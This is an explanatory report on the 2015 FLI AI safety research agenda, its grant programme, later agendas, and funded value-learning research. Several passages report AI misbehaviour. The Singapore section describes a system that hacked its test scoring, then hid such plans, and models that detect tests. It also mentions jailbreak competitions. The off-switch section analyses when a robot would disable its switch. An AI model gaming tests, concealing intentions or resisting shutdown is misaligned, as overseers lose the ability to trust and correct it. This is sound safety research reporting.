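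An AI system is *corrigible* if it does not resist being corrected or switched off. The document suggested that researchers might achieve this by changing how a system scores outcomes or makes decisions. Giving the system a large reward for being switched off would not work, because it would then have a reason to provoke its owner into switching it off. A capable system may also gather resources, such as information or freedom of movement, because they help with almost any goal. The document proposed studying goals of limited scope and running experiments on simple systems that show this kind of behaviour.

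### Where the problems came from, and what was missing

Much of the list reorganized existing research. The material on verification came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and from control theory, the engineering of self-regulating machines. For control, the drafters cited psychologists and engineers who had studied how people supervise automated equipment. They drew the economic questions partly from Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, and some of the legal ones from Ryan Calo. Researchers in any of these fields could find familiar work in the document and a reason to apply for a grant.

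The long-term part depends much more on Bostrom, on technical reports from MIRI, and on Stephen Omohundro, who had argued in 2007 that self-improving machines would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The text names MIRI only once, though, near the end, as a group whose approaches other researchers could "extend or critique". To justify the whole section on computer science, the drafters quoted a 1994 warning by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers had credible means of making them safe. The concern therefore had a respectable history within AI long before Bostrom's book, although Etzioni later disputed Bostrom's fears.

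Despite the rise of deep learning, the document mentions neural networks only once, in a sentence about verifying them that cites works from 2006 to 2010. It does not mention language models. It comes closest in a passing reference to "powerful prediction systems", as an example of machines that the standard theory of agents does not easily describe. A large language model begins as such a system, since it learns by predicting the next piece of text.

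"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not propose research on interpreting the inside of a trained network. It describes an agent that engineers assemble from separate modules, with one to predict events, another to hold the goals and another to learn. Engineers could find such an agent's goals by looking in the right module. A large language model instead consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and its developers cannot point to the ones that hold its goals, if it has any. The lack of research on interpreting networks is the document's largest omission. It also weakens the emphasis on proof, because a proof needs a precise description of what the system is supposed to do and how its parts work.

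### The printed version

*AI Magazine* published the document on 31 December 2015, with Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as its authors. The structure and the definitions stayed the same. Most of the changes are small, but a few affect the meaning:

- In January the drafters had asked how armies could fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that responsibility would "be distributed". In print they asked how responsibility could stay with specific people, and whether such weapons would become the favourite tool of oppressors or terrorists. FLI had published its letter against autonomous weapons in the meantime.
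- The January text describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the preferences of an actor who is "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself". The printed text refers to a "rational or nearly rational actor", which is a better description of most people, though still a generous one.
- The authors cut some technical suggestions, including one on methods for making strong statements about the performance of learning algorithms.
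- The authors kept the opening of the conclusion but rewrote the rest. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reported that people had called their agenda "anti-AI", rejected the label, and wrote that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the technology's effects are beneficial.

The rewritten conclusion is firmer than anything in the letter, whose signatories had recommended the research without calling it a duty.

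### Ten years later

Like the 2015 list, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was an attempt to state which research problems matter most. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark sat on the eight-member planning committee.

The contributors arranged research by the stages of a system's life (assessing its risks, developing it, and controlling it after release) instead of dividing it into short-term and long-term problems. One likely reason is that some of the long-term problems had already appeared. The contributors describe an AI system that found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developers trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. In 2015, the drafters had expected this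 sort of behaviour from systems that were "very capable and general".

| In 2015 | In 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verification | Includes testing and other evidence as well as proof |
| Validity | Specification and validation | New name, with more on disagreement between people |
| Security | No main heading | Spread over robustness, adversarial testing and containment |
| Control | Control | One of three main areas, and includes monitoring of AI across society |
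| Economic effects, law and ethics | Mostly outside the scope | Some questions remain under risk assessment and validation |
| No equivalent | Risk assessment | New main area |

The 2025 Singapore Consensus repeats the two questions about building the system right and building the right system almost word for word. But its glossary attaches the second question to "validation" and uses "validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. This change can easily mislead a reader who goes from one document to the other. If a robot covers a dirt sensor and the sensor then reports a clean floor, the failure of validity is the sensor's under the 2025 definition and the robot's under the 2015 one.

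In 2015, verification meant proof, or at least methods that give high confidence in formal properties. In 2025 it also included "qualitative" justifications, because the contributors acknowledged that formal methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. Researchers rely instead on tests, deliberate attacks, and interpretability, the study of how a trained model represents things internally. Interpretability might show, for example, that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it.

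Security no longer has a separate heading, though the problem has grown. Many attacks on language models would work even if the software were proven free of bugs, because a user can get a harmful answer by wording the request cleverly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates the earlier agenda, reports that people in one competition found over 60,000 such attacks that got past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.

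Other new topics follow from how developers now build AI systems. A language model gets most of its knowledge from text on the web, so researchers study whether removing dangerous material before training makes the model safer. The 2026 edition reports an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after training did. Risk assessment is new as a main area because nobody knows in advance everything a large model can do. Its methods include *uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without help from AI. The 2015 document suggested secure test-beds for systems at various levels of capability, but only in half a sentence. Its drafters did not foresee that some models would recognise a test and change their behaviour, which the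 2026 edition treats as a serious obstacle to testing.

Some ideas from the long-term part have lasted. The 2025 agenda has sections on corrigibility and containment. Inverse reinforcement learning survives in "assistance games", in which a system has to work out a person's goals while helping to achieve them. The 2026 edition has no separate section on corrigibility, but a companion report on AI agents includes the ability to interrupt them among its ten principles.

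These similarities are weak evidence that the 2015 document shaped later research, because Russell and Tegmark helped write both agendas and the two questions about building systems were already standard in systems engineering. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that many of its research directions could count as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015, which shows that the old list remained a reference point in the field. But the list was so broad that almost any later agenda would have fitted somewhere in it.

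The scope has since narrowed. The 2026 contributors concentrated on general-purpose AI and explicitly excluded self-driving cars, the leading example in 2015. Both Singapore agendas also exclude policy research, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had included. But the 2026 contributors concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers needed stronger incentives to use them. They proposed research on the processes and incentives inside AI companies, and added a fourth main area, on preparing society for failures and misuse.

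## How the money was raised and the proposals were chosen

Elon Musk promised his $10 million on 15 January 2015, four days after FLI published the open letter. His reason, according to FLI's press release (reproduced in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015), was that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important, and he agreed with them. CSER (2015), which Musk also advised, reported the same day that most of the money would pay for technical research on AI and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI issued its call for proposals on 22 January and announced the winners on 1 July.

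### What Musk paid

Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, described the $10 million gift as a pledge, and FLI's tax filings do not show how much of it Musk paid. The news organisation ProPublica summarises the filings in *Future Of Life Institute*, which lists total contributions from all donors of $2.1 million in 2015, $3.3 million in 2016, $2.3 million in 2017, $2.7 million in 2018 and $2.4 million in 2019. The summaries don't name the donors.

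Musk may still have kept his promise, because much of the money may never have passed through the accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI explained in its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), that it would direct the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a donor gives money to a public charity, which becomes the legal owner, and an adviser, in this case FLI, recommends where to send it. A payment from Musk into the fund would therefore count as income for the community foundation, not for FLI.

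FLI's figures for 2015 fit this explanation. According to its annual report, FLI spent $2.9 million that year, 89 per cent of it (about $2.6 million) on research grants. But its tax filing lists total expenses of only $1.7 million. Unless the two documents follow different accounting rules, nearly $900,000 of the grant money must have come from outside FLI's own books.

VICE World News later listed Musk's gifts to FLI as $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021, though the first figure may just be the amount he pledged. Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022) also lists the second gift, among the Musk Foundation's grants. That gift was separate from the $4 million of the original pledge that FLI kept back for later grants. FLI's *Finances* page credits Musk with paying for the world's first academic grant program in AI safety but gives no sum. Tegmark told VICE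 World News that Musk had no role in FLI's decisions about grants.

### Three equal instalments

FLI set aside $6 million of the pledge for the first competition. The fullest account of what followed is GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why Open Philanthropy added its own money. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then running Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. FLI's staff reviewed the account before publication, which may have softened its criticisms.

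Musk's $6 million came on the condition that FLI pay out $2 million a year for three years. Nearly all the projects were to start together in September 2015, so funding short ones could leave money unspent in later years. For example, if the chosen projects cost exactly $2 million in the first year and a quarter of that went to one-year projects, the rest would need only $1.5 million in each of the next two years. FLI would then spend $5 million in all, leaving $1 million unspent.

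Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, helped FLI work around this. He and his colleagues looked for one-year and two-year projects that could spread their spending over a longer period, and many of the applicants they approached agreed to do so. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about ten projects would probably have lost something of value without his work on their budgets.

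The way the money arrived also made planning harder for people with three-year projects, because FLI had to give them three consecutive one-year grants. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI warned that a committee would read each annual report and could end, cut or enlarge the grant. This protected FLI against projects that made little progress, but a professor who hired a doctoral student with FLI's money could count on only the first of the several years of support the student needed. Some grantees told Open Philanthropy that a single long grant would have made planning and hiring easier.

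### What FLI asked for

FLI offered two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small team for up to three years. Center grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would set up a research center on AI policy and forecasting. FLI said it would judge proposals for both by whether they were "topical" and "impactful".

To be on topic, a proposal had to be about making AI more robust or beneficial, not merely more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. Applicants could qualify by studying such systems directly or by solving a nearer-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step. The second option was broad enough that André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted to speed up the verification of machines such as self-driving cars, could compete for the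 same money as MIRI, which wanted to study superintelligence.

Reviewers were to judge a proposal's impact by how much good it promised per dollar. They were to multiply a project's chance of success by its importance if it succeeded, so a project that was unlikely to succeed could still win. Under this rule, a project with a 5 per cent chance of a result worth 100 points beats one with a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 8. Nobody could measure the importance of a result in AI safety, so the reviewers had to rely on their own views of the subject. FLI also asked them to consider scientific rigour, the investigator's qualifications, the effect of the grant on careers, and plans to publicise the results.

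FLI wanted to fund research that nobody else would fund. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (the main American funder of academic computer science), DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) or a company. It used the phrase "fishing for money" for researchers who described an existing program in new words and carried on as before. It promised to reject such proposals and to stop funding any it had accepted by mistake.

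The promise was difficult to keep. FLI asked finalists to list all their current and pending funding and to explain how the project fitted into their current research, which gave reviewers some evidence to judge by. But an expert in one of the established fields behind the priorities document could still propose familiar work in good faith. From the start, Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, though it was far from clear to its staff that most would have. By 2017 it had become more worried about researchers relabeling old work.

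FLI did not require applicants to have an academic post, a degree or previous publications on the subject, and it offered to name organisations that could administer a grant for anyone without a university affiliation. FLI lists two of the winners, Kaj Sotala and Long Ouyang, under Theiss Research rather than a university.

### Overheads

The rule that caused the most confusion was FLI's 15 per cent cap on overheads, the part of a research grant that a university usually takes for buildings, administration and other general costs. The cap was well below the usual rate on American federal grants. If a university normally adds 55 per cent to a project's direct costs, a researcher who needs $200,000 for salaries and travel has to raise $310,000. With a 15 per cent cap, the researcher has to raise only $230,000, and the university receives $80,000 less.

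The cap made FLI's money go further, but it left researchers to persuade their universities to accept it. Some applicants didn't know whether or when they had to negotiate. Open Philanthropy's advisers heard about this from applicants, and Lempel told FLI. He believed that FLI made most of the changes he asked for in its communication with applicants.

### The first round

Applicants had until 1 March, less than six weeks after the call, to send a first proposal. A project proposal needed a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short draft budget and a curriculum vitae. Nearly 300 people and groups applied for a total of $105 million, an average of about $350,000 each and more than 17 times what FLI had to give. The total is rough if it comes from the first round, when FLI asked only for approximate costs. The response shows that many researchers were willing to describe their work as AI safety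 to get funding, but it is weaker evidence of what they cared about.

FLI kept the names of its outside reviewers secret, as is customary in academia. It described the first-round reviewers as experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some from industry. In its annual report, FLI counted 16 grant reviewers. It polled the reviewers on how many of the initial proposals were of high quality and gave the result to Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to contribute. Lempel and his colleagues then read the proposals. According to GiveWell, they thought the proposals were strong overall but found significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate had implied.

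Open Philanthropy attributed this to FLI's awkward position. FLI was working with it to choose the best research while also asking it for money, and only the first role called for frankness about weak proposals. The two organisations had other misunderstandings, the most serious of which was over the timing of the public announcement. Open Philanthropy took the blame for that one, and considered all of them minor compared with what FLI had achieved.

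Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and became its chief executive, was then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. He helped Lempel read the first proposals and joined FLI's review panel. Near the end of the first round, he argued for 11 proposals that Open Philanthropy thought would probably not have advanced otherwise. FLI advanced ten of them. Four of the ten won grants, and the panel rejected another four. Open Philanthropy's notes don't show whether the panel rejected the other two or the applicants withdrew.

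So one adviser, Amodei, may have been responsible for four of the 37 grants. Open Philanthropy took the four proposals' success in the second round as a sign that his judgment had been good. This evidence is weaker because the second-round judges were not entirely independent of him, as he took part in the panel's meetings too. Open Philanthropy did not name the four projects, so outsiders cannot check how they turned out.

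### The pressure to ask for less

FLI invited the successful applicants to send full proposals by 17 May, with up to 15 pages on the research for a project and 20 for a center. Its first-round reviewers in AI had suggested that the final judges would prefer many small projects to a few large ones. FLI therefore told the finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and another significant increase at $100,000. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. GiveWell's page summarises the advice as saying that requests below $100,000 had better chances, which is slightly more definite than the e-mail it quotes.

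The case for small grants was sound but incomplete. Nobody knew which line of research would matter, and with $6 million FLI could try many cheap ideas or a few expensive ones. FLI also suggested that a small grant could lead to a larger one. But a full proposal took as much work for $100,000 as for $500,000, so a well-funded professor could reasonably decide not to apply for a small grant.

Several finalists told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. They stayed in, but others left between the rounds, including some from leading institutions whose proposals Open Philanthropy had thought strong. Its staff had no chance to ask why, but suspected that the budget pressure was one cause and that it also helped explain why FLI funded so little work on current topics such as deep learning.

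Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 for that project, less than 2 per cent of the total, to work on how to tell when such a network is about to be wrong. Some other projects applied to machine learning in general, including neural networks, but few researchers had made these networks their main subject.

Small budgets are only part of the likely explanation, because specialists in deep learning had several reasons to stay away before FLI said anything about keeping costs down. FLI had told applicants that it could not pay for computing facilities or other expensive equipment, which deep learning depended on. Companies were offering these researchers resources that no grant of this size could match. The priorities document also gave them little to start from.

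The winners' budgets were low, with a median of about $130,000 across the 32 project grants. Ten grants were below $100,000, the minimum FLI had originally given, and the largest, $342,727 for Stuart Russell at Berkeley, was well below the original maximum. Many of the projects were to last three years on an average of around $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost more than that, and in 2017 it was still trying to understand how the projects managed on so little money.

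### The June panel and Open Philanthropy's money

Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend a grant of at least $1 million. It decided the amount at the panel's meeting in late June, where its representatives focused on the proposals whose funding depended on the size of its grant. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* dates the award to August, a month after FLI announced the winners.

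Open Philanthropy gave money both to support the research itself and to build the field. It wanted the academics who applied to feel that their time had been well spent, because good researchers who were rejected the first time might not try again. Its staff thought it was too early to be confident about which projects would prove useful, and they were glad that the panel had chosen a wide range of approaches without favouring either the universities or the existing AI safety organisations.

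Open Philanthropy also listed the grant's risks. The research might prove useless, a risk it considered inherent to the subject. More attention to AI might encourage governments to introduce harmful regulation, although it expected the grant to make this less likely on balance. It also had some doubts about relying on FLI's volunteers.

About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Eight grants at the average size of $148,626 would total $1,189,008, almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave, which supports this figure. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million from the outset, and Open Philanthropy decided to give only after concluding that nobody was likely to raise the cap. But without Open Philanthropy's money, the panel might still have funded some of the eight by cutting other budgets. In that case, part of Open Philanthropy's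 contribution would in effect have made other grants larger.

Many of those involved knew each other. Of the three people who had drafted the priorities document, Tegmark was president of FLI, Dewey helped administer the competition, and Russell won the largest project grant. Bostrom, the head of Dewey's institute in Oxford, won the largest grant overall. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, a staff member who took part in its decision. Beckstead had worked at the institute and was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had submitted two proposals. MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

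None of this proves favouritism. Russell would have been a strong candidate in any competition on AI safety, and the field was so small that excluding everyone with a connection from the panel would have lost much of the available knowledge. Outside reviewers also assessed the proposals. But the reviewers' names and the rejected applications are secret, so the public has to take the fairness of the choice largely on trust. Open Philanthropy, by then one of the funders, saw all the proposals and the panel's written reports and was pleased with the decisions.

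### How much FLI awarded

FLI has published several totals for the same 37 grants. Its announcement of 1 July, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), gives "about $7 million", its annual report gives $7.1 million, and its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Another version of FLI's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives $11 million because it adds Open Philanthropy's grant to the whole of Musk's pledge, including the $4 million that FLI had not yet awarded.

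The amounts on FLI's list of recommended grants add up to $6,704,830: $4,756,023 for the 32 projects, $1,500,000 for one center, and $448,807 for four grants for conferences and education. This total is the most useful one because anyone can check it grant by grant.

The two funders had made $7,186,000 available, which is close to the figure in the annual report and $481,170 more than the list. FLI has not explained the difference. The rule of $2 million a year may have left part of Musk's money without a project, as Open Philanthropy had feared. The $6.5 million figure is about $205,000 less than the list. It may reflect grants that FLI later reduced or did not renew, or it may be a loose rounding.

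FLI sorted the grants by type, not by subject. The subject groups in the following table are this report's own, and several projects could fit in more than one.

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share of total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning values | 7 | $1,314,939 | 19.6% | Russell, $342,727 |
| Reliability, verification and explanation | 10 | $1,660,144 | 24.8% | Percy Liang, $255,160 |
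| Theory of highly capable agents | 6 | $656,750 | 9.8% | Benja Fallenstein, $250,000 |
| Policy, forecasting, economics, ethics and training | 14 | $3,072,997 | 45.8% | Bostrom, $1,500,000 |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% | |

In the call, FLI had expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education. The actual split was close to this. The first three subjects in the table, which are mostly technical, received 54 per cent. Bostrom's policy center, which Oxford shared with Cambridge, received 22 per cent, and the other policy, forecasting, economics and ethics projects received 17 per cent. Conferences and education received 7 per cent, less than half the planned share.

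Apart from the center, the 13 grants in the last group total $1,572,997, slightly less than the ten on reliability, verification and explanation. Bostrom received the maximum FLI had advertised for a center, which was more than all seven projects on learning values received together.

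## Funded work on learning what people value

Seven of the 37 grants funded research on how a machine could learn what people want or how they make moral judgments. FLI recommended $342,727 for Stuart Russell at Berkeley, $227,212 for Owain Evans at Oxford and $50,000 for Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The other four projects, led by Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi, Daniel Weld and Kaj Sotala, totaled $695,000. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" had expressed doubt that anyone could write down everything people care about. If that is right, a machine has to learn much of it from what people do and say, even though people often act against their own wishes.

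### Inverse reinforcement learning and its flaw

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores whatever happens, and the machine learns by trial and error to score highly. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes somebody's behaviour and works out which reward function would make those actions the best ones. Russell described the problem in 1998, 17 years before FLI chose his project, and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000.

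A machine cannot observe preferences directly, so it needs an assumption about how they lead to choices. The usual assumption is that people choose optimally, apart from random slips. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that assumes optimal choice will conclude that she values smoking. Random slips cannot explain her behaviour, because they would make her skip some days. The algorithm may correctly predict her next cigarette and still be wrong about what she wants, so good predictions do not prove that a machine has learned someone's values.

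### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Even a person who never made mistakes could be a poor teacher. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) therefore treated value alignment as a game played by a human and a robot. Russell was one of the paper's four authors.

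The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a set of reward parameters, θ, which describe what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value was before the draw. In every round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward, calculated with the human's θ. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and gets better at this as it learns θ. It does not adopt the human's tastes, so a robot that learns she wants coffee will fetch some without wanting any itself.

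Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches her turn, and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. If she considers only her own turn, she should make two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But the robot infers from two staples that she prefers staples, possibly by a lot. It acts on the average of the values of θ that would explain her choice, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that she values them about equally.

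| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51, so the two are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips become the better choice above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, she should teach the robot by making one of each. Acting alone, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

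The best way to teach a task can therefore differ from the best way to perform it, and a robot that assumes it is watching the best performance will sometimes misinterpret a good teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot watched a demonstration in the first half of each run and acted alone in the second. It estimated the reward significantly more accurately after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply collected as much reward as possible. In one example, the teaching demonstration visited both valuable areas on the map, while the other went straight to the best area and stayed there. An algorithm played the human in both conditions, so the experiment shows that teaching can help but doesn't show whether real people would teach this way.

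The game is also easier to solve than most games with hidden information. Because only θ is hidden, the robot needs to track only the current situation and the probability of each value of θ. This result assumes that the two players agree on a joint strategy beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, again including Russell, reduced the computation required by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

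*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training machines on rewards learned from their users, raises a more basic objection. An efficient solution to the game might be for the user to send the parameters to the machine, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. In the office example, she could announce "0.49". The model assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and only has to communicate it, but real people often cannot state their values and may not have settled them. The agenda nevertheless credits the model with two important insights that motivated its own approach.

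Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked FLI for funding the 2016 paper, along with DARPA, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI, but did not say how much each had paid for. FLI had hoped to fund research that agencies such as DARPA would not, so this overlap is some evidence that it did not always succeed. In 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues had already described a closely related idea, an assistant that helps a user whose goal it can't see, though they treated the user as part of the environment and not as a player with a reason to teach. FLI's grant probably helped Russell's group go further or faster, but the group had other money and a well-developed starting point.

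### The off-switch game

The same group used the model to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. The kind of machine the priorities document warned about treats the switch only as a hazard, like a power cut. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that treats its owner's decision as information about what she wants.

The robot has a plan worth U to its owner. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting her, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or tell her about the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

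Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner always judges correctly, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so leaving the switch alone and waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational owner, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the plan could be good or bad. The robot needs no special rule about obedience, because free information cannot make a decision-maker worse off on average.

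The result weakens once the owner can make mistakes. If the owner in the example is right with probability r, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 10r − 4. That is more than the 2 from acting at once only if r is above 0.6. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, acting at once is worth 9, and waiting is better only if the owner is right more than 95 per cent of the time. A confident robot with a fallible owner therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

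Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot relies on its own estimate of r. If it wrongly judges a competent adult to be as unreliable as a toddler, it will override her when she is right. The theorem does not solve the problem of control, because it depends on the robot having a good model of human error, and no complete model exists.

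For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the incentive to wait as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the owner lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is the rate at which that probability rises as the plan gets better. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the owner's choices follow the plan's true value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the owner overruled its best guess at random.

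Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that trying to solve the problem by making the robot extremely unsure of everything makes it less useful, and that the loss increases with the number of actions it can choose from. They also admitted that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

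*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's network, covers any pattern of beliefs and human errors. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, and criticises the original game's bell curve and simple error model as typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who may not see the whole situation. It cites Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

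The original off-switch paper also had mixed funding. Its acknowledgments list FLI, Open Philanthropy, the National Science Foundation and the two Berkeley centers that had supported the earlier work.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Russell's group modelled human error mainly as random noise, with errors becoming less likely as the stakes rise. Evans worked with Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman of Stanford on errors that follow a pattern. They considered false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses much of its value after a short delay but relatively little with each further delay.

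In the simplest version of hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If both offers are 30 days further off, she compares 100/31, about 3.23, with 110/32, about 3.44, and plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. An algorithm that assumes consistent choice cannot infer from these choices whether she wants the extra $10.

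Evans and colleagues applied the idea to people walking to lunch on a simple map. Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop near the end and goes in. Discounting can explain this. Suppose the doughnut is worth 10 to her and the cafe 18, and she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to it. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the cafe five, so the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the cafe 18/6 = 3, and she heads for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, 18/3 = 6. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

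Neither route makes sense for a perfectly rational walker. If Alice had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The usual algorithm would have to treat her behaviour as noise. The new algorithm starts with a large set of possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own temptations and how erratically they act. It calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route, and combines this with how plausible each was beforehand. One good explanation of Alice's route is that she values the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

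The algorithm often finds several possible explanations. If a noodle shop on Beth's longer route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed, or she may have had another reason. The algorithm keeps both possibilities open until it has more evidence, which is safer than settling on one.

In one test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, taking the longer route to the cafe. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, even though the walker went there less often, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent of them also thought the walker preferred the cafe.

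This is weaker support than it may appear, because the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points already includes an even split. For 50 people who each give one answer, the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points. In another test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single walk. People and the algorithm agreed on the three best kinds of explanation for each walk, but there were only four kinds. The clearest result came from 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the cafe. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation.

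All three tests compare the algorithm's inferences with onlookers' guesses. Nobody asked a real walker what she wanted, so the algorithm and the onlookers could both be wrong in the same way. Evans and colleagues listed a better standard of comparison and more realistic settings as priorities for further work. A harder problem is that the algorithm models only the errors its designers thought of, so it will misclassify any other error as a preference or as noise. Adding more kinds of error does not fully solve this, because the same behaviour then fits more combinations of values and mistakes.

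Of the papers from these grants, this one is the easiest to connect to FLI. All three authors credited FLI's grant by its number. Stuhlmüller and Goodman also had money from DARPA, and Goodman from the US Office of Naval Research, but FLI is the only funder listed for Evans. However, the paper appeared in December 2015, about three months after most of the projects were due to start, so some of the work had probably begun before the money came.

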